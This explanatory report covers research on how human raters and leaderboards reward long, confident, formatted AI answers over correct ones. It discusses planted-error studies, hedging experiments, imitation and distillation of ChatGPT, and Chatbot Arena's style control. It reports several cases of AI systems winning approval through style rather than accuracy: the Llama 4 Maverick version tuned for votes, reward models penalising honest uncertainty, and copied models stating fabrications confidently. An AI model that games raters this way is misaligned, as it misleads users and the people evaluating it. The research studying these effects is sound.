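| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowd raters scored a long answer 66 points lower when it contained several major factual errors. Halving an answer's length lowered its score by 72 to 121 points, depending on the version. A long answer with several major errors therefore had an expected score of 58% against a short correct one. It was also rated level with a long, correct answer in poor grammar.

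The experts reacted much more strongly to major errors, which lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points. They preferred a short correct answer to a long one with major errors, with an expected score of 69%. But they too rated a long answer with one minor error well above a short correct one (1137 against 1029), and they rated a long answer with several minor errors about the same as the short correct one.

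The major errors were obvious. The example answer on stress in Wu and Aji's paper recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, which a reader could doubt without medical training. Crowd workers gave answers with major errors an expected score of 41% against a correct answer, most likely because many did not read closely. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting, but a person reading 240 words a minute reads only 80 words in that time, and two long answers contain 200. The experts took about two minutes per comparison.

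Inattention would pull every rating towards 1000, which fits the crowd's narrow range, but it doesn't explain why the crowd consistently preferred long answers. Workers who skim can still see which answer is longer, and many may have chosen on that basis.

The expert ratings are uncertain because each version appeared in only about 33 of the 200 comparisons, so chance could move a rating by 100 points. The 270-point gap for major errors is probably real, but smaller differences between versions may not be. Agreement between the two groups was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

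Wu and Aji thought a single overall choice might hide what raters had noticed, so they also asked for separate choices on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy alone, crowd workers rated short correct answers (963) almost the same as short answers with several major errors (955). Experts rated the long answers in order of accuracy, with 1180 for the correct version, 1090 for the one with a minor error and 1044 for the one with several minor errors. A more precise question seems to help only raters who already read for errors.

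### Longer explanations and the same mistakes

Raters who choose the longer of two answers may simply prefer detail. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether length also makes people believe an answer. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test ranging from high-school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o and were told not to look them up. The models were right between 50% and 63% of the time on the questions the researchers selected.

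The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to participants.

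In a further experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Yet AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none, and the statistical test favoured the conclusion that length made no difference to discrimination. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, one short explanation reached the correct answer by way of the false claim that collisions conserve velocity. (They conserve momentum.)

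The pattern also appears when people predict what a model will do. In an experiment from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants guessed how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the models' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

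The researchers also asked participants to estimate how well they would do in each subject without help. People who rated their own knowledge above 50% were not statistically significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.600 against 0.579). This is evidence about self-confidence more than expertise, because the researchers did not test what participants knew.

### Hedged answers

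The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded by beginning its explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose strongly with each step. The researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so participants were responding to the phrase alone.

Responding to how confident an answer sounds would be useful if models sounded unsure when they were likely to be wrong. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve, because recognising a doubtful answer doesn't supply the correct one. Raters only have to accept or reject an answer, so recognising doubtful ones is most of their job.

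In practice, models hedge too rarely for this to help much. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so a rater who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted all of those errors. Most wrong answers simply stated the answer, and only 2.1% were openly assertive. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, though, at 64.0% compared with 40.2%.

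Well-placed hedges can make people less likely to accept wrong AI answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hedged only the AI partner's contributions they knew were wrong. Acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. The researchers then placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the flagged errors and by 18.4 points on correct contributions overall, and neither change was statistically significant. The number of errors was small, so a modest benefit remains possible, but placing the hedges perfectly required knowing the answers in advance.

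*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters are also biased against uncertain wording in the human preference data that developers use for RLHF. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias in reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. This creates an incentive during training to remove honest doubt.

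People read hedges differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese and showed them difficult geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

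In a separate test on MMLU questions, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 16% of the time in the other three languages. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this may not protect Japanese readers, because participants were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is an ordinary part of polite Japanese. Participants never saw a full answer, so the experiment measures the effect of the phrase alone. Raters who can read the full answer have more information to judge it by, although the results on length suggest that the extra text may not help them.

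### Why confidence persuades

Hosking and colleagues expected raters to take confident statements as true and complex language as a sign of knowledge. They linked both expectations to language ideology, the idea from research on speech that a speaker's style and tone bias people's judgements of the speaker's trustworthiness and intelligence. Psychologists call the tendency to trust confident people the confidence heuristic. The name comes from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), which reported three experiments with college students.

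The students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise (24 fictional stocks, according to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked). The moderate adviser's probabilities matched the outcomes reasonably well, while the overconfident adviser's were more extreme than the outcomes justified. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, credited the adviser with more correct predictions, so confidence had changed how they saw the track record.

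Hosking and colleagues cite Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), who found that listeners believe non-native speakers less. If this is because their speech takes more effort to process, prose that is easy to read should be more believable. Steyvers and colleagues explain their length effect similarly, citing persuasion research in which longer messages seem more credible without containing more information. They conclude that their participants processed explanations at a shallow level. Complex language had no such clear effect in Hosking's experiment, where crowd workers found about as many factual errors in simple answers as in complex ones.

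Trusting confident people makes sense when they are usually right, and people can stop doing so when they learn otherwise. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident and either right or wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Confidence helped advisers who were right, but those who were confident and wrong got low credibility ratings.

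In a second study, where feedback was either missing or cost money, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident. Confidence thus affects how much people check as well as what they believe, which could explain why Hosking's crowd workers overlooked mismatches with the prompt in front of them.

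Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found much the same with AI advisers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, chosen because people often get them wrong. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right model persuaded them no more often.

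Paid raters and ordinary users seldom learn whether they judged an answer correctly, so they have little chance to discover that a confident model is unreliable on some subject.

Wrong AI answers can also make people less willing to admit that they can't judge. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 310 people answered questions and could decline to commit to an answer. Participants without AI declined in 44% of their responses. Those who could ask for AI advice, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong every time, declined far less often. In a later experiment, participants earned $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, but access to AI advice still made them less willing to say that they didn't know.

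## Small models that copied ChatGPT's style and passed with crowd workers

In the spring of 2023, several developers unintentionally made wrong answers convincing, as researchers had done on purpose in the experiments on tone and planted errors. They trained small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on answers from ChatGPT. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and many people in the industry began to think that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

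Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Several of them had just released their own imitation model, Koala.

### How the researchers made and rated the copies

The researchers could build a large training set without querying ChatGPT because people were already posting their ChatGPT conversations online. They combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site for sharing them, with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They used up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

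They then fine-tuned three existing models, continuing their training on this material. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. At each point in a conversation, training raised the probability that the model would produce the next token of ChatGPT's reply, and nobody checked whether the reply was right.

71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. Workers saw two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They earned about $15 an hour. The researchers left out prompts about code because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, but kept factual questions.

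Workers rated the best copy as equal to ChatGPT or better on about 70% of the prompts. This figure includes ties, so it does not show that workers preferred the copy. Two equally good models would also reach 70% if raters declared a tie 40% of the time. Still, a 13-billion-parameter model made with a few weeks of work seemed roughly as good as one of the best products on the market.

### What the automatic tests found

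The researchers also ran tests with known correct answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; HumanEval, which asks for short programs; and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers of a few words. On all three, fine-tuning on the broad collection of conversations either did not improve the model or made it worse. Adding more conversations did not help, but starting from a larger model did.

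The researchers also tried a narrower kind of imitation, fine-tuning the LLaMA models only on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. The conference version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added school mathematics problems, on which the copies did no better, and news summaries. The summaries were scored by how many words they shared with a reference summary.

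| Training | Natural Questions, 7B model | Natural Questions, 13B model | News summaries, 7B model | News summaries, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT examples of the same task | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

The 13B model that crowd workers rated about equal to ChatGPT answered about half as many factual questions correctly, and fewer than it did before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT. It may not have lost any facts, though. Natural Questions requires answers of a few words, and the researchers suspect that training on chatty conversations conflicts with this kind of test. The gain from narrow imitation probably also came from a change in the form of the answers, not from new knowledge, since six thousand examples can cover only a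 tiny part of what the test covers.

Summaries are an exception, though the researchers give it little attention. Broad imitation training improved the 7B model's summaries nearly as much as training on summaries did. A summary draws on a text in the prompt, so a model can write a good one without having memorised much.

### Why style is easier to copy than knowledge

The researchers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on several surface features. To set a ceiling for similarity, they also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set that ChatGPT wrote to the same prompts.

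| Feature | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

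Tone reached the ceiling with the smallest amount of data in the table, and length and structure came close to it with the largest. Almost every ChatGPT answer has the same tone, so a model is trained on thousands of examples of it, while a particular fact may appear in the conversations once or never. Gudibande and colleagues point out that the imitation data is about a thousand times smaller than the data used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. They think a model gets its knowledge there, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to bring that knowledge out.

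Imitation may even train a small model to make things up. Suppose the training set contains a correct ChatGPT answer about an event that the small model's earlier training didn't cover. The model can't connect the answer to anything it has learned, so the example teaches it to make specific, confident statements without information to support them. The researchers take this argument from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others.

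Copying ChatGPT also improved the models in some ways. They followed instructions far better than the original LLaMA models, which often failed to do what the prompt asked, and they wrote less toxic text because they imitated ChatGPT's cautious answers.

### An answer that is well written and wrong

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy, or "actor". REINFORCE plays an episode to the end, adds up the rewards and makes the actions that led to a high total more likely. These totals depend heavily on luck, which makes learning slow and unstable. An actor-critic method adds a "critic" that learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The actor then learns from whether an action went better than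 predicted, which is a steadier signal.

ChatGPT's answer explained most of this correctly. The imitation model wrote an answer of the same shape, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. It listed four differences:

| Claim in the imitation model's answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic uses a single critic, while REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action | Standard REINFORCE has no critic |
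| Actor-critic uses a single actor, while REINFORCE has a separate actor for each action | REINFORCE has one policy that covers all actions |
| Actor-critic learns the policy and the actor together, while REINFORCE learns them separately | The actor is the policy |
| Actor-critic chooses actions by an optimistic estimate of their value, while REINFORCE uses the critic's estimate | Optimism is not part of the standard method, and REINFORCE has no critic |

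The researchers call the answer completely inaccurate, although its opening sentence correctly describes actor-critic methods as combining a policy with an estimate of value. A rater who has never studied the subject sees two tidy lists of technical differences and has little reason to prefer either. If that rater declares a tie, the wrong answer counts as a success for the imitation model.

### How far time and knowledge explain the verdict

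Gudibande and colleagues write that they were at first surprised by how good the copies were, and the crowd workers' ratings supported that impression. After the automatic tests, they concluded that imitation was a "false promise" and that developers of open models should work on better pre-trained models instead. In the conference version they kept their results but softened their conclusion, writing that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output but does not close the gap in ability.

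"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes the ratings to raters' lack of domain expertise or time, but it did not test these two causes separately. No experts judged the same pairs of answers, and no crowd workers got extra time or a reference book.

The actor-critic answer suggests that both matter. Only someone who knows REINFORCE, or looks it up, can tell that it has no critic. But the answer also contradicts itself, because "actor" and "policy" are two names for one thing in its first sentence and separate things in its third difference. Someone reading slowly could notice this without training in the subject.

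GPT-4's ratings complicate the explanation that crowd workers lacked time and knowledge. When the researchers gave it the same comparisons, its verdicts followed the same trends as the crowd's, with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was under no time pressure and had far more knowledge than most crowd workers, so a judge can favour a familiar style even without those limitations.

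The crowd workers may also have been right more often than the test scores imply. They judged overall quality, not correctness, and many prompts probably had no correct answer. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries, 31% asked for a piece of writing and only 16% were general questions. If the test prompts had a similar mix, about a quarter were general questions after the researchers removed code and non-English prompts. On the rest, a fluent model that follows instructions may have been as good as ChatGPT. Nobody labeled the 255 pairs for correctness, so the study doesn't measure how often workers accepted wrong answers.

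### Training on a stronger model's answers since 2023

Developers kept training small models on the output of larger ones, a practice called distillation. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), Lion's developers replied to the "false promise" claim. They reported that Lion, another model trained on ChatGPT's output, improved on earlier imitation models but still trailed ChatGPT on intricate reasoning.

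In mathematics, later distillation passed on much more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and used that reasoning to train smaller open models. One of these started from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, the distilled model scored 72.6% on competition problems, while the same starting model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning without R1's reasoning.

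Large gains of this kind take a lot of data. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled models with Qwen models fine-tuned on a small, carefully chosen set of reasoning examples. At 32 billion parameters, the DeepSeek model scored 91% on a broad mathematics test and 83% on the much harder AIME competition, while the Qwen model scored 87% and 37%. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's solutions, often left small models worse at mathematics than before. It mostly helped on tasks chosen because the small models were far behind.

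Facts have remained harder to transfer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested the same distilled 32B model on two sets of factual questions. After distillation, its accuracy fell from 9.7% to 7.4% on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard test, and from 64.1% to 63.0% on TriviaQA. A distilled 8B model fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. Averaged over the two tests, all five distilled models did worse than the models they started from, although one lost only 0.4 points.

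One cause may be the confidence that Schulman warned about. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that student models inherit the teacher's failure to recognise uncertainty, and that this leads them to invent answers, mostly to questions where they lack the facts.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found another cause in a controlled experiment, reported in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They trained a small student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than finished answers. A moderate amount of this distillation during pre-training improved both reasoning and factual recall. In a later stage of training, it still improved reasoning, but the student recalled fewer facts than one trained on ordinary text alone.

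The teachers were confident about the next step in mathematics and much less confident about the next word in general prose. By the later stage, the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident and only 5% of those on which it was least confident, so the teacher gave the weakest guidance on the facts the student still had to learn. When He and colleagues used the teacher only for tokens it was confident about, the student kept large gains in reasoning and about 97% of the factual recall that ordinary training produces.

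### The same gap in open models of 2025 and 2026

Google's open Gemma models are useful for studying the gap between human votes and test scores today because the company publishes both. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that learned partly from a larger teacher model. The report presents votes from the public site Chatbot Arena as Elo ratings.

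| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1220 | 1338 | 1302 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.6% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2% | 10.0% | 24.9% |

Gemma 3 did more than copy a style, since its mathematics improved greatly. But its recall of facts hardly changed while its rating rose by 118 points. Voters slightly preferred it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's larger closed model, which answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. The voters weren't necessarily fooled. Few people ask a chatbot questions as obscure as SimpleQA's, so their votes contain little information about this weakness.

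According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), voters in June 2026 rated the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 about level with open models of 744 billion parameters or more. A second version, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time, was rated 13 points lower, which means the larger version would win about 52% of the votes between them. But the larger version scored 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, while the smaller one scored 8.7%. On a hard test of command-line work, they scored 36% and 14%. Their scores were close on several easier tests, so voters with everyday questions may have seen little difference. The report's main results table has no test of short factual recall like SimpleQA.

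Size also still affects how much closed models know. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families and found that the smaller models recalled almost no facts that the larger ones missed.

Searching the web can make up for some of what a small model lacks. It raised the weaker Gemma 4 model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.7% to 17.2%. A small model can also learn a more careful style. Google DeepMind found that training on examples with hedges and refusals improved scores on factual tests without hurting other scores.

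## Public voting on Chatbot Arena, and how length and formatting shift it

The ratings that put Gemma 3 slightly ahead of a larger and better-informed model come from Chatbot Arena. Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities opened the free site in spring 2023 as LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Developers quote its ranking when they launch a model, and by April 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). Unlike the paid raters in most studies, its voters bring their own questions, and nobody tells them what to value in an answer.

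### Two hidden models and one vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only A and B (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The visitor can continue the conversation with both before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations in which a model's or company's name appears, so that voters can't go by reputation.

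By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. Voters have no time limit and can look anything up, but nobody pays them or tells them afterwards whether they chose well. They may know a lot about the question they asked, or they may have asked it because they don't know the answer.

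### How votes become a ranking

The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each AI model one strength score, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

A reward model uses the same formula to score single answers, whereas Chatbot Arena uses it to score whole AI models. A computer searches for the Arena scores that make the actual votes most probable.

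If model A beats model B in 75% of their battles, the odds are three to one, so the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Multiplying the scores by about 174 and adding a constant puts them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles.

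Only the gaps between models' Arena scores matter, since adding 50 points to every score would not change any prediction of how people will vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, therefore keeps one older model fixed at 1114 points so that scores can be compared over time. A high score means that voters preferred a model's answers to its rivals' answers, but it does not show how many of those answers were correct.

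Ranks are less precise than they look. A model's rank is one plus the number of models ahead of it after allowing for statistical uncertainty, so several models can share a rank. MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) reports that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first.

### Adding length and formatting to the formula

In August 2024, users were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. The operators answered in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* by adding four surface features to the formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. They call this style control:

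P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))).

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each g is the weight that voters give to that feature, which the computer estimates together with the strength scores. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it relative. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

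| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest weight. Formatting seemed to matter more when the operators left length out of the analysis, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so some of length's effect showed up as an effect of formatting.

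If two equally strong models use the same formatting, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, the length difference divided by the total is 400/800, or 0.5. Multiplying that by the weight of 0.249 gives about 0.12. The formula then gives A a 53% chance of winning, compared with 50% at equal lengths. That is worth about 22 points on the site's scale.

The true effect may be larger, because LMSYS also "normalizes" each ratio but does not say how. Analysts often divide a feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. If LMSYS did this, and the standard deviation were 0.25 (an invented value), z would be 2 and A's chance would be 62%, worth about 87 points. Length could then hide a considerable difference in strength.

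Style control changed many ranks:

| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The small models from OpenAI and xAI fell behind most of the leading models, and the two Claude models rose. The top model kept its place, so style wasn't the only reason models did well.

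### Why a longer answer may deserve to win

A length effect does not by itself show that voters choose wrong answers. If voters ignored length and picked whichever answer covered more of the question, longer answers would still win more often because they usually cover more, and the formula would assign a positive weight to length. Voters who just like long answers would produce the same weight.

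The formula accounts for some models being better than others, and it bases the weight on length on cases where a model's answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. But a model may write more when it works through a problem properly. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS therefore calls its analysis observational and said it wanted to run randomized trials.

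If length partly reflects quality, style control underrates models whose longer answers are better. A ranking with style control estimates how models would compare if their answers looked alike, and it doesn't necessarily reflect their accuracy any better.

Experiments that deliberately vary length give better evidence of whether length itself changes raters' preferences. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one. Arena's voters ask their own questions, so they may read with more interest than those workers did, and nobody has run the same test on them.

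### Emojis and a cheerful tone

By early 2025, answers on the site had become noticeably more emotional. In April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each answer's emoji count and tone to the formula. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones from very negative to very positive.

Emojis made almost no difference, with a weight of −0.004. A very positive tone helped slightly, with a weight of 0.029 compared with −0.026 for a neutral one. Length still mattered far more, at 0.238. In a simple count, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but stronger or wordier models may also write more cheerfully, which the count doesn't adjust for.

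Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating merely negative ones 65% of the time. The operators suspect that users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred models that complied. That preference is sensible, although the same style would be a defect in most other answers.

The weights on style stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, according to LMArena's July analysis.

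### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the launch announcement, in which Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people could only download a different version.

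On 8 April, after users complained, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement Willison also reproduced, it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena promised to rank the downloadable version and said it was updating its policies.

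In the released battles, Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the ranking, since neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally and some older systems ranked above widely used Claude models.

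With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. It should have fallen much further if length and formatting explained most of its advantage over the downloadable version, so Meta must also have changed something that the four features don't measure. That could be tone, real improvements in conversation, or both. Tone is a possibility because the experimental version dropped in rank when the operators controlled for tone, emojis and formatting together. The ranks can't show whether the experimental version made more factual mistakes than the downloadable one.

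Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions and attributed uneven results on other services to software that still needed adjusting. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, later gave an example of the experimental model's habits. When a user asked what time it was, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

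The episode drew attention to how much companies could test on the site before a launch. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions between January and March 2025, as The Decoder reported. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best benefits from luck, because the highest score is often too high by chance. Singh and colleagues estimated that ten near-identical entries could gain about 100 points. They also found that training a model on more data from the site improved its results there, though it did slightly worse on outside tests.

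LMArena rejected the study's conclusions, arguing that the simulation wrongly assumed all the versions were equally good, that the ranking includes only the version a company finally releases, and that it is good if testing helps developers match the preferences of millions of people. The last argument works if the aim is to please users, but it is much weaker for someone who uses the ranking to find the most accurate model.

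Since September 2025, the site has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before public release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until the released model has collected enough new votes.

### Whether voters reward wrong answers

Chiang and colleagues compared the public's votes with the judgments of more careful raters. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model, or GPT-3.5. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The paper calls the students experts, but the questions were not limited to their fields. Their advantage was that they checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

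The voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

But the models were badly matched, which makes agreement easy. In the battles with Llama, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time and the first student chose it 89% of the time. If both had picked winners at those rates without reading a word, they would still have agreed on about 75% of the battles. Doing the same calculation for each pair of judges, and ignoring ties, gives these figures:

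| Judges compared | Agreement, Llama 2 13B battles | Expected by chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5 battles | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and student 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and student 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Student 1 and student 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

In most comparisons, the voters agreed with the students only a little more often than chance would predict, even allowing for ties, which would probably lower the chance figures somewhat. The students didn't always agree much more often with each other, and the researchers say this was mostly because some prompts had no single right answer.

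The voters still agreed with the students that GPT-4 Turbo was better than both of the other models, but they gave it smaller wins. Careless voting would have this effect. If a fifth of the voters clicked at random, a model that deserved to win 89% of its battles would win 81%. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, whereas mistakes that consistently favour a style can change the order. This sample is poorly suited to finding the second kind because one model is so much stronger than the others.

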